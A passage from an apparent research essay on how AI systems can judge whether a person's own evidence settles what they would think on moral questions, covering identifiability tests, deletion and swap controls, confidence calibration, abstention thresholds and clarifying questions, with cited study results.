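One reply is that Maria's present answer also depends on what she happened to read and whom she happened to meet. Ignoring what she would think after reflection wouldn't remove those influences. But it matters who controls them, because a company that chooses what Maria and thousands of others read can push them all in the same direction, while chance encounters are less likely to.

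Another reply is to let Maria choose how she reflects. She could decide whose arguments she wants to hear, what facts would matter to her and how long she needs. This answers part of Horne's objection, because it gives the actual person authority over the process. It works less well if she has never thought about how she would want to reflect, or if somebody has already influenced whom she trusts.

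Researchers can also test how much people's conclusions depend on the order in which they hear the same arguments, or on which source they start with, by randomly assigning people to different orders or starting sources. If the groups reach very different conclusions, nobody should present one group's result as what reflection reveals. Similar conclusions would be encouraging but not conclusive, since opposite effects on different people could cancel out. Researchers can't run the experiment both ways on Maria, because she can't forget what she heard the first time.

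Some changes in a person's view depend less than others on how the person reaches them. If Maria opposes paying donors only because she believes that most paid donors die within a year, correct information could change her view whatever order she hears it in. If she is torn between respecting choice and preventing exploitation, the facts may not settle which should take priority. A model could make separate predictions, for example that she would accept payment if she learned that donors stayed healthy, but not if she learned that most of them were desperate for money. Researchers can test such predictions by giving people the information, without assuming that Maria could reach only one view.

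## Testing whether the person's evidence settles a question

Even if Maria has firm and stable values, her record may fit more than one account of what they are. If every account that fits leads to the same answer to a question, a system can still attribute that answer to her without knowing which account is correct.

### The formal test

Let E be Maria's evidence. A weighting specifies how much each value matters to her, and W(E) is the set of weightings that fit E. The evidence settles a question when every weighting in W(E) gives the same answer, and leaves it underdetermined when two of them give different answers.

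Researchers who help people choose between complicated options already use this idea. *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (Corrente, Greco and Słowiński, 2012) calls one option "necessarily" preferred to another if it is at least as good under every scoring formula that reproduces the person's past choices, and "possibly" preferred if it is at least as good under at least one of those formulas.

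The same problem arises with reward models. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data equally well. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that developers often don't need to find the right one, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome.

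Suppose Maria can help either her family, who would gain a, or some strangers, who would gain b. She gives weight w to her family and 1 − w to the strangers, so she favours her family when:

w × a > (1 − w) × b, which is the same as w > b ÷ (a + b)

The right-hand side is the threshold that w has to exceed. Two past choices narrow w down:

| | Family's gain | Strangers' gain | Threshold | Whom Maria favours |
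|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | Family, so w is above 0.40 |
| Past choice | 3 | 7 | 0.70 | Strangers, so w is below 0.70 |
| New case | 7 | 3 | 0.30 | Family |
| New case | 9 | 11 | 0.55 | Depends on w |

W(E) contains every w between 0.4 and 0.7. All of these values exceed 0.3, so the first new case is settled. The second case is underdetermined because Maria would favour the strangers if w is 0.5 and her family if w is 0.6.

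A model could easily answer the second case anyway. Suppose its training leads it to assume that almost everybody's w is close to 0.5. Both of Maria's past choices fit that assumption, so her record doesn't correct it, and the model predicts that she would help the strangers. If it assumes that w follows a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02, it will give that prediction a 99% probability. It could also cite the time she chose strangers over her family. A model that assumed w was close to 0.6 would predict the opposite from the same record.

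When several values are involved, a computer can search for a weighting that reproduces all of Maria's choices but reverses the predicted answer. If none exists, the question is settled. If the search finds one, the system can show it to her as proof that her choices leave the question open, much as *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding with a set of representative value functions* (2021) suggests. The two sets of weights that fitted "family comes first" but disagreed about lying to the police are an example.

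### When some choices are mistakes

The example so far assumes that Maria always chooses according to her weights, but real people often change their answers when a decision is close. If Maria had favoured the strangers in the first past case and her family in the second, w would have to be both below 0.4 and above 0.7, so no weighting would fit. A program that doesn't check for this might then report every question as settled, because all the members of an empty set trivially agree.

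One solution, which *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) describes, is to accept formulas that depart from the person's stated preferences as little as possible. Another is to model the mistakes. Suppose the probability that Maria favours her family is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w − threshold) ÷ s))

Here s measures how erratic her choices are. Every weighting is now possible, so somebody has to decide how badly one must fit before the system rejects it. Suppose the system keeps every weighting w that makes her two past choices at least a twentieth as probable as the best-fitting w does.

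| s | Chance she follows her weights when w is 0.05 from the threshold | Range of w that remains | Is the case of 7 against 3 settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92% | 0.34 to 0.76 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 73% | 0.25 to 0.85 | No |

If Maria is as erratic as in the second row, two choices do not settle even the easier case. If she had favoured her family in four separate cases like the first one, the lower end of the range would rise to 0.39, and the case would be settled again. This holds only if her mistakes are independent, so four choices made in the same angry hour should count for less.

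### The weightings a test allows

The example also assumes that Maria multiplies each gain by a weight and compares the results. But she might follow a different rule, such as helping her family unless the strangers stand to gain 3 or more. That rule fits both of her past choices, yet it favours the strangers in the case of 7 against 3. Once the test allows rules like this, her past choices no longer settle the question. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) used simulated people who allocated kidneys by similar rules, with thresholds, tie-breaks and benefits that mattered less as they grew.

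The test would be useless if it allowed every imaginable rule, because a rule can always include an exception for the new case. Allowing only w = 0.5 would settle every question, but it would make the model's default part of the test. Any choice between these extremes is an assumption about how people decide. A developer should state that assumption and check whether the result changes under a somewhat wider set of rules.

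More data can't always replace such assumptions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, under one standard account of how people compare short stretches of behaviour, in some tasks even error-free choices never reveal which behaviour is best. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough either. Maria may have favoured the strangers because she cares about them or because she misjudged what they would gain, and deciding between these explanations requires an assumption about how likely such errors are.

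### Removing the evidence

Nobody can list every weighting that fits a box of letters, so developers using an LLM need rougher tests. The simplest is to delete the personal evidence and see whether the prediction changes.

Suppose three models start with different defaults for w. Each model keeps its default if that value fits Maria's two past choices, and otherwise changes it just enough to fit.

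| Default w | w after seeing her choices | 7 against 3: without and with evidence | 9 against 11: without and with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Just above 0.4 | Strangers, then family | Strangers, then strangers |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Family, then family | Strangers, then strangers |
| 0.8 | Just below 0.7 | Family, then family | Family, then family |

The middle model gives the same answers with and without the evidence, even though Maria's evidence settles only one of the two cases. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show whether the evidence confirms the default or has no bearing on the question.

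A changed answer is also ambiguous, because LLMs often answer the same prompt differently on different runs, as GPT-5-mini did in Suchecki and Florès's test. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) repeats the original prompt to measure how much the answers vary by chance, then changes a single field of the profile and checks whether the answers differ by more than that.

Deletion also shortens the prompt and changes its format, so its effect can be misleading. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 which drug programmes had advanced beyond mid-stage trials. They gave the model a file of mostly genetic evidence for each of 286 gene-disease pairs. Deleting the file raised accuracy from 78% to 84%. Accuracy was also lower than with no file when the model received another pair's file or the correct file with its numbers scrambled, so the researchers couldn't attribute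 the effect to the file's contents.

The model seems to have relied on the names. When Brilli and Georgila hid the gene and disease names but kept the numbers, accuracy fell to 53%, about the same as the majority baseline. In a separate test on 96 questions about biology papers, hiding names made no difference when the model had the whole relevant passage. When the researchers had blanked out every word of the passage except the names, hiding the names as well lowered the score by 13.5 points. The model depended more on knowing whom or what the question was about when it had less evidence.

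People's names could matter in the same way. A model may have read a famous person's views during training, and an ordinary name can suggest an age or nationality. A removal test should therefore hide names as well as delete the evidence, though hiding names can remove context that the model needs.

Brilli and Georgila also recommend a positive control to check that the test can detect evidence at all. They added a line that gave the right answer 95% of the time, and accuracy rose to 96%. For Maria, a developer could insert an invented statement that clearly settles the question and see whether the prediction follows it. If it doesn't, the model is probably ignoring that part of the prompt, and the developer can't learn anything about her real evidence from an unchanged answer. Passing the control shows only that the model can follow an explicit statement, which is easier than combining hints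 from several letters.

### Swapping in another person's evidence

Replacing Maria's letters with Ben's keeps the prompt in roughly the same form, which avoids some of the problems with deletion. But it usually changes what the letters are about as well as who wrote them.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tested a system that predicted the category of a user's news article, such as politics or sport, with the help of six of the user's other articles. They replaced those six articles and measured how much accuracy fell.

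| History given to the system | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and similar in content | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| None | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| None, using a system trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |

The user's own history had a large advantage over a random user's, but most of that advantage disappeared when the replacement history covered the same topics. A list of the articles' categories, without any text, reproduced 86% of the gap between the user's own history and a random user's. For users the system had not seen in training, the advantage over a similar user's history was only 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

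The last two rows show another problem with deletion. The system was trained with histories, so it did badly without one, and the 4.8-point loss overstated how much the history helped. A fair comparison needs a second system trained without histories. This problem arises when a developer has trained a model to use Maria's letters, but not when an ordinary LLM receives them in its prompt.

The same mistake is as easy to make with values as with news categories. If we replace Maria's letters about organ donation with Ben's letters about football, the prediction may change only because the model no longer has anything about donation. A better replacement would come from someone who wrote about donation and reached a different conclusion. *PRIME* (2025) replaced the histories of Reddit users with those of more and less similar users, found that every measure of performance fell, and concluded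 that its system captured the individual. But it had only 41 users to choose from, so even the most similar user may have written about different things.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, run two separate checks that simply swapping in another user's records would combine. They first check whether a user's selected records make the correct answer more probable than no records do. If so, they replace the records one at a time with another user's record of a similar situation, and check whether the original helps more. They choose each replacement without looking at what the other user did, so the match can't favour either result. A record that helps no more than its replacement may just be a useful example of the task.

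Both checks need the person's real answer, so a developer can use them to test a system on questions whose answers are known, but not to find out whether Maria's evidence settles a new one. A swap can also leave a prediction unchanged for a good reason. If Ben's w lies between 0.5 and 0.8, his evidence settles the case of 7 against 3 the same way as Maria's.

### Comparing models with different defaults

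The three hypothetical models disagree about the case of 7 against 3 until they are given Maria's choices, and then they all predict that she would favour her family. They disagree about 9 against 11 with or without her choices. When models disagree without the evidence but agree once they have it, the evidence has probably determined the answer.

The comparison works only if the models have different defaults. If their defaults were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52, all three would predict that Maria favours the strangers in the case of 9 against 11, and their agreement would not show that her evidence settles the question.

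Real models often have similar defaults. Huang and colleagues found that ten models weighed values in nearly the same way, and *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models gave the same moral verdict as one another 91% of the time on average. Disputed questions are especially risky. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that even the best models often defaulted to a single verdict, usually "acceptable", on the dilemmas that divided people most. The models' ten most common values made up 82% of the values mentioned in their reasons, compared with 35% for people's ten most common values. Several models could therefore agree about Maria on the very questions where her view is hardest to guess.

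Models can also agree on the direction of an effect but not on its size. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) repeated simulations of users on three models and examined the two kinds of agreement separately. Suppose Maria's letter about selling blood plasma raises one model's probability that she accepts paying donors from 20% to 40%, and another's from 40% to 70%. The letter moves both predictions toward acceptance, but the first model still predicts that she rejects paying donors and the second predicts that she accepts it, partly because they started from different probabilities.

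### Asking a blind reader

A reader who hasn't seen Maria's answer or the model's prediction looks for passages that favour one option over another. It isn't enough for a passage to be about kidney donation, because people who accept paying donors and people who reject it may be equally likely to have written it.

In their interview study, Su and colleagues had a blind reader grade the strongest evidence from 0 to 3. A general disposition scored 1, a value or habit that clearly applied scored 2, and an explicit statement about that kind of situation scored 3. In 81% of cases, a second reader agreed with the first about whether there was any evidence. But two readers can agree and both be wrong, and the evidence they found predicted people's choices poorly. A blind reader can also rely on the same stereotypes as the model.

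A cautious system could require a score of 3 before attributing a judgement to Maria. Such explicit evidence was very rare in the interviews, so the system would seldom answer. Even an explicit statement may not cover the details of a new case.

### Asking which facts are missing

A model can also list the unknown facts about Maria that could change her answer. For the question about kidney donors, the list might include whether she knows anyone on dialysis and whether she has ever been desperate for money. A developer can then have the model predict her answer for each possibility. If the predictions differ, the question isn't settled until someone finds out which possibility is true.

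Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Is He Extroverted?*, tested how well models can find such facts. They took 300 questions from the scripts of *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office* in which one character asks another to make a choice, such as whether to stay with them. The models saw the preceding dialogue, with names hidden, and the character's age, sex and relationship to the person asking. They had to list the missing facts most likely to influence the choice, such as whether the character was shy.

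The researchers compared these lists with ones people had written, using a score called F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when a list leaves out facts or adds others. The models scored between 0.30 and 0.48. The best one, Qwen3-32B, found 58% of the facts people had listed, and 41% of its suggestions matched theirs. A perfect score is unrealistic because only 59% of each annotator's facts overlapped with those of the others.

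People and models also looked for different kinds of facts. Relationships made up 25% of the facts people listed but 3% to 14% of those the models listed, while the models named goals more often. If moral judgements follow the same pattern, a model might treat a question about Maria's brother as settled without asking how close she is to him.

GPT-4.1's suggestions scored higher than people's for their influence on the choice, at up to 1.77 out of 2 compared with 1.65. But GPT-4.1 also did the scoring, and it may have favoured suggestions that matched its own reasoning, even though its ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample of 100. The models are no longer leading ones, and the researchers have yet to test whether supplying the missing facts improves predictions. The list is more useful for finding gaps than for showing that there are none, because it may omit the decisive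 fact.

### A model's own account of its evidence

It isn't enough to tell a model to use only Maria's evidence and then ask whether it did, though that would be much easier. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, show why. They had models answer questionnaires as people who knew little about a subject, and tested whether the models' own knowledge still affected the answers.

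The questionnaires covered 178 obscure but real products, ingredients, companies and organisations. The researchers paired each with an invented name of similar form, such as "Psyllyer humb" for the fibre supplement "psyllium husk". They discarded any invented name that a model identified as familiar. In the main test, the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item, and the model rated it from 1 to 7. If the model could answer as someone who had never heard of the item, it should have rated real and invented names about equally.

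In a separate check with 24 of the real items, two models answered 96 questions each and never claimed to know an item. But among items with a good record, the five models rated the real ones 0.32 points higher than their twins on average (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41). The gap appeared in every model, and 72 of the 88 real items scored higher than their twins.

For items with a bad record, the average gap between real items and their twins was only 0.08, because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. When the question was directly about a known danger, as with household chemicals and food additives, models rated the real items 0.36 points lower than their twins. When the question was less direct, such as whether the person would buy from a company, models rated the real items 0.44 points higher, perhaps because real names were more familiar. Lee and colleagues grouped the questions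 this way only after seeing the results, so the explanation is tentative. But the opposite effects are a good reason not to rely on a single average when testing for leaks.

The gaps are modest compared with those for prompts describing an expert who could use their knowledge, where the models rated items with good records at least 2.8 points higher than those with bad ones. Some of the 0.32 points may also come from the names, since an invented name can look less appealing or plausible than a real one. The researchers had no ratings from people who really didn't know the items, so they couldn't measure how far the models' ratings differed from those people's.

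The experiment tested knowledge of products, not moral views, but the same method could test for a model default. It shows that telling a model to ignore Maria's letters does not have the same effect as deleting them and starting a new conversation. It also gives reason to doubt that a developer could create models with different defaults just by telling them to assume different things about people.

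Models' audits of their own work have similar limits. Sun and colleagues had 12 models write about users from three facts, then asked each model which of its claims went beyond those facts. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its claims, while an outside judge flagged 49%. Kimi-K2.5 flagged 58%, while the judge flagged 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, though with so few models this could be chance. The number of claims a model flags may depend more on how strict it is than on how well it keeps to the evidence.

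The audits were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. When one response had many unsupported claims and another had few, the model's own audit ranked them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could therefore use the audit to decide which predictions about Maria to check first, but not to show that any of them are grounded in her evidence.

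A correct answer doesn't prove that the evidence settles the question either. *MIRAGE* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant can reach the same correct answer by finding the right document or by guessing from what remains of the conversation. It therefore requires the assistant to state whether its records can answer the question and which document contains the answer, and counts a response as grounded only if both the source and the answer are correct. This rules out many lucky guesses on factual questions, but when making a value judgement, the assistant could name a real letter from Maria and still draw a conclusion that the letter doesn't support.

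A model's explanation is still useful if the developer treats it as a hypothesis. Suppose the model predicts that Maria would accept paying kidney donors and cites her letter about blood plasma. The developer can rewrite the letter to argue against selling plasma, leave everything else unchanged, and run the prediction several times. If the model predicts acceptance just as often as before, the letter wasn't the reason for its answer.

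## Declining, flagging and asking

Suppose somebody asks Maria's AI assistant what she thinks about paying kidney donors, and her record doesn't settle the question. The assistant can do more than answer or stay silent.

| Output | Example |
|---|---|
| An answer | She would say that paying donors is wrong. |
| An answer with a flag | She would probably say it is wrong, but the only evidence is a letter from 2016. |
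| Several answers with their assumptions | If she puts free choice first, she would accept it. If she puts protecting the poor first, she would reject it. |
| A question to Maria | Should people be allowed to sell their blood plasma? |
| A refusal | Nothing in her record shows what she thinks about this. |

The best output depends partly on whether anyone can supply the missing information. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. A system finds the correct rule, that employees qualify after two years, and answers yes without asking how long the person has worked there. They have worked there for only fourteen months, so the answer is wrong. In Baidya's framework, a system should ask when the person could supply the missing information and decline when no reply would help. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests assistants that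 operate a person's phone, separates details that the user's history can supply from details that only the user knows. An assistant should search Maria's letters before asking her something she has already explained.

Sometimes the record shows that Maria has thought about a question and can't decide, like the people who preferred to flip a coin between two kidney patients. A system with that evidence has no reason to decline, because it can answer that she is undecided.

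### How sure a system should be

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and declining scores 0. If the probability that an answer is right is p, the expected score for giving it is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

The expected score from answering is above 0 when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than k ÷ (1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. If a wrong answer loses three times as much as a right one gains, k is 3 and the system should answer only when p is above 0.75. The threshold is 0.5 when k is 1 and 0.9 when k is 9. If a test counts only right answers, k is 0 and guessing never lowers the score.

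Maria has a better claim than the developer to choose k. She may not mind if her assistant gets her taste in films wrong, but she may mind a great deal if it tells her family that she approves of something she finds repugnant.

Maria's uninformative profile showed that confidence can come entirely from the model default. A system should therefore attribute a judgement to her only if her evidence settles the question and its confidence is above the threshold. The threshold is still necessary when the evidence settles the question, because a model can misread that evidence and because Maria's own answers vary. If the confidence is above the threshold but her evidence does not settle the question, the system can still report that most people reject payment and that nothing in Maria's record shows whether she agrees.

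### Accuracy and coverage

Suppose a system faces 100 questions about Maria, each with several possible answers. Her evidence settles 40 of them. The system gets 85% of those right, but only 40% of the other 60. If it answers all 100, it gets 34 + 24 = 58 right.

Now suppose the developer adds a detector meant to pass only the settled questions. It passes 30 of them, but also 15 unsettled ones. If accuracy within each group stays the same, the system gets 25.5 + 6 = 31.5 of these 45 questions right, so its accuracy is 70% and its coverage is 45%.

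| Policy | Coverage | Accuracy | Score if k is 1 | Score if k is 2 | Score if k is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 58% | 16 | −26 | −68 |
| Use the detector | 45% | 70% | 18 | 4.5 | −9 |
| Answer only settled questions | 40% | 85% | 28 | 22 | 16 |
| Decline everything | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detector raises accuracy by 12 points, but if k is 3, the system would still do better to decline every question, because its 70% accuracy is below the 75% threshold. The 15 unsettled questions that the detector misses cause 9 of the 13.5 errors. Improving the detector slightly would therefore help more than slightly improving how well the model reads settled evidence.

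### Asking a model how certain it is

The easiest way to build a detector is to have the model state its confidence. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested this on real people's opinions. They gave four models a person's profile and two possible responses to a question, and asked which response the person had preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time. The models also rated their certainty from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted ratings above 80 as high.

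| Model and data | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when certainty was high | Share of questions with high certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, American opinion surveys | 63.5% | 80.4% | 16% |
| GPT-4, PRISM conversations | 72.8% | 90.8% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B, opinion surveys | 62.9% | 70.6% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5, opinion surveys | 56.9% | 56.8% | 97% |

GPT-4's certainty ratings were informative about its accuracy, but relying on them meant leaving most questions unanswered. It was highly certain about only 480 of the 3,015 survey questions. GPT-3.5 was highly certain about nearly everything, and its highly certain answers were no more accurate than the rest.

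The survey results don't show whether GPT-4 was certain because of the profile or because most people would have chosen the same response. To help separate these explanations, Dong and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with only the least important fact in each profile. The number of survey questions it answered with high certainty fell from 480 to 10, so its certainty on these questions seems to have depended on the profile. On PRISM, the number fell only from 120 to 92, and accuracy on those 92 was still 88%. There, GPT-4 was probably certain mostly because one chatbot reply was better for almost anyone. A certainty rating of 80 could therefore reflect knowledge of the person in one dataset and, in another, the answer GPT-4 would give for almost anyone.

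The researchers also let models declare a tie. The models seldom did, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 59% to 42% on a dataset of people's reactions to distressing news. A tie is also a poor substitute for abstention because it means the person likes both responses equally, not that the system can't tell which one they prefer.

People given the same profiles did no better than GPT-4. On 300 survey questions, the majority vote of three strangers was right 63% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. This suggests that the profiles contained too little information.

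Later work gives mixed support for relying on a model's stated confidence. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) had models judge relevance while playing characters with different personalities, then used a statistical program to combine their judgements. The program did worse without the models' stated confidence. But the characters were personality types, so the result doesn't show that a model's stated confidence reflects how well it understands a real individual.

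*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested a recent model, GPT-6 Luna, on legal questions where it had to pick the correct statement of what a court had decided, or decline if none was correct. When none was correct, it still picked one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91%. Declining whenever stated confidence was below 90% removed many of the errors, but finding a threshold that works requires questions with known answers.

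### Whether models follow a rule for declining

Models seem to have an internal measure of confidence that affects whether they answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining. Low confidence in the first round was by far the best predictor of declining in the second.

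They then changed the confidence of one model, Gemma 3 27B, directly. They compared its internal activity on questions where it was confident with its activity on questions where it wasn't, and added the difference while it answered new questions. This made it decline less often, and subtracting the difference made it decline more often, so the model's confidence helped determine whether it declined.

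However, a model may not apply a threshold that a developer states. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four small open models at three stages of their training. The prompts stated a scoring rule under which the models should answer only if their chance of being right was above a threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this average to 91%.

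The added line changed how often the models declined without making them adjust to the risk, though a developer could easily mistake that jump for obedience to the threshold. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% left the share of declined questions almost unchanged, and without it, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold. They barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was right.

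Larger models respond more to stated thresholds but still don't always follow them. Moon cites earlier work in which four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they scored worse than if they had declined every question. A developer can check a system for Maria by asking it the same questions at several thresholds. If it declines a question at 60% but answers it at 90%, it isn't applying the threshold consistently.

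Leading models also vary widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20 has a rate of 20 ÷ 40, or 50%, although only a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

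| Model | Hallucination rate | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | Autumn 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | Autumn 2026 |

The first two figures come from a comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026) with both models at maximum effort. The firm revised its questions in October, so the rates may not be strictly comparable. But they show that a leading model doesn't have to guess most of the time, and that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less guessing. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score because that score penalises wrong answers.

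### Training a separate selector

A developer can also have a separate model decide whether to show an answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used an unchanged copy of Qwen3-14B to answer questions and trained a second copy, the selector, to judge whether those answers were right. The selector learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 factual questions. The researchers used a separate set of 500 questions to convert the selector's scores into probabilities, and showed an answer only if its estimated probability of being right was above a threshold.

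On new questions from the same dataset, the selector had 30.9% coverage, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the original model's own confidence. The error rate among the answers shown was also lower, at 14.5% compared with 23.0%. Higher coverage usually brings more errors, so the selector was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training the answering model with rewards and penalties did not consistently improve results.

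The selector did much worse on another factual dataset. It still beat the filter, but declining every question would have scored higher. Moon found a similar problem when moving a calibrated threshold from one set of trivia questions to another. If a selector can fail on new factual questions, a developer has little reason to trust one trained on survey answers to work on moral dilemmas.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

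Some methods promise to keep the error rate among answered questions below a chosen limit. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, start with calibration questions whose answers are known. For each possible threshold, they count how many predictions the system would have given and how many of those were wrong. Luck could have made the observed error rate too low, so they add a margin:

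upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of predictions given, and γ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is above the upper limit. The system uses the threshold that allows the most answers while keeping the upper limit below the target.

Suppose the target error rate is 20%, and a threshold lets through 200 predictions, of which 20 are wrong. With γ at 5%, the upper limit is 10% + 8.7% = 18.7%, so the threshold passes. But if the developer compares ten thresholds, one may pass by luck. To keep the overall risk of that at 5%, γ must be 0.5% for each threshold, which raises the limit to 21.5%, and the threshold fails. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the target can't be met.

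The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and later cases are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source and their order makes no difference. Even when they are, the guarantee covers only the average error across people, and the system can be wrong much more often about some of them. Suppose it gives equally many answers about each of 1,000 people, and is wrong 5% of the time about 900 of them and 55% of the time about the other 100. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, which meets a guarantee of at most 20%. But if Maria is one of the 100, most of what the system attributes to her is wrong. More calibration data from other people would only make the estimate of the overall rate more precise.

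The developer could calibrate on Maria alone. Dong and Shinnou also describe a more exact limit, which works better with small samples. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate on her is below 20%, the system would need to get 14 out of 14 predictions about her right, or 21 out of 22. If it answers only 16% of questions, as GPT-4 did on the opinion surveys, Maria would have to answer nearly 90 questions to check 14 predictions. The result would apply only to similar questions.

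### Questions with no answer key

Factual tests have reference answers, so researchers can tell whether a model was right to decline. Maria can provide reference answers by saying what she thinks today, but nobody has them for her considered judgement. A selector trained on today's answers would learn to approve predictions that match her first reaction, even where reflection would change it.

A model's confidence may also mean something different when the question is about a person's values. It can be unsure who won a prize because the fact was rare in its training data, but its confidence about what Maria values may reflect only how much other people agree with each other.

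Another problem is that people's answers to the same question vary. If Maria says on 80% of days that paying donors is wrong, a system that understood her perfectly would still be right about her next answer only 80% of the time. With a confidence threshold of 90%, it would always decline. A developer can avoid this by having the system predict her usual answer instead, if she has given enough answers to show what it is.

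Very few studies seem to test abstention on individuals' moral judgements. The experiment by Dong and colleagues comes close because it used real people's opinions, but many of those opinions were not about morality. A direct test would let a system decline to answer when predicting people's moral verdicts, and would report its accuracy and coverage for each person. Researchers should calculate the majority baseline on only the questions the system answered, since those may be the easier ones. They should also check that the system declines more often when they remove the relevant letters.

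### Choosing what to ask

If Maria is available, asking her the original question is often simplest. Other questions are useful when she would find the original hard to answer, or when one reply could settle several cases.

A question is worth asking only if some possible reply would change what the system does. Suppose k is 3, and the system gives a 60% chance that Maria thinks paying donors is wrong and a 40% chance that she finds it acceptable. Neither is above 75%, so it declines and scores 0. It could ask one of three questions, with these invented probabilities of a yes:

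| Question | Yes, if she thinks payment is wrong | Yes, if she finds it acceptable | Expected score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you care about fairness? | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Do you know anyone on dialysis? | 10% | 25% | 0 |
| May people sell their blood plasma? | 10% | 80% | 0.44 |

The answer to the first question would not change the system's probabilities. A yes to the second would raise the chance that Maria accepts payment to 62.5%, and a no would raise the chance that she rejects it to 64%. Neither is high enough for the system to make a prediction, so it would decline either way.

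For the third question, however, there is a 62% chance that she says no, and the system would then assign an 87% probability to her rejecting payment. If she says yes, it would assign an 84% probability to her accepting it. Both are above the threshold, so the system would answer in either case, with an expected score of 0.62 × 0.48 + 0.38 × 0.37 = 0.44. This is the value of the information, and the system should ask if that value exceeds the penalty for interrupting her.

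The same reasoning applies to the weight w that Maria gives her family over strangers, which her past choices placed between 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose five cases are waiting, with thresholds of 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, and every w in the range is equally likely. Asking her about the middle case settles three of the five, whichever way she answers. Asking about the first case has a five-in-six chance of settling only that case and a one-in-six chance of settling all five, for an average of 1.7. But if her w is close to 0.55, she is most likely to waver on the middle case, so the system shouldn't rule out half the range based on one reply.

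When the evidence is letters rather than numbers, an LLM has to come up with its own possible accounts of a person. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses prompts that list several candidate profiles of a user, each with a probability, and ask for the question that would best reveal the user's preferences. Another version lists separate preferences, each with its own probability. Whole profiles can represent values that tend to go together, while separate preferences make it easier to describe someone who combines them unusually. Both versions depend on what is listed, because a model won't choose a question to test an account of Maria that isn't on the list.

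### Tests of asking before answering

Experiments suggest that getting a model to ask is easier than getting it to ask only when it should. In *iPrefBench*, adding a separate clarification stage could greatly increase the number of questions assistants asked. The assistants then found more of the missing information and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions were unnecessary. Some tests don't let the model decide how many questions to ask. One version of *PrefDisco* (2025) instructs a model to ask a fixed number before answering, even if it has learned enough sooner.

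Baidya trained a small model to choose between answering, asking and declining, using questions from four existing datasets. After training, the model declined 58.1% of the questions it should have declined, up from 13.3%, and its rate of unsupported answers fell from 42.7% to 33.8%. A more elaborate search system without this training had a rate of 51.7%, higher than the basic system's. Baidya attributes this to better search finding more plausible-looking material, which encourages a model to answer. A better search of Maria's letters could have the same effect.

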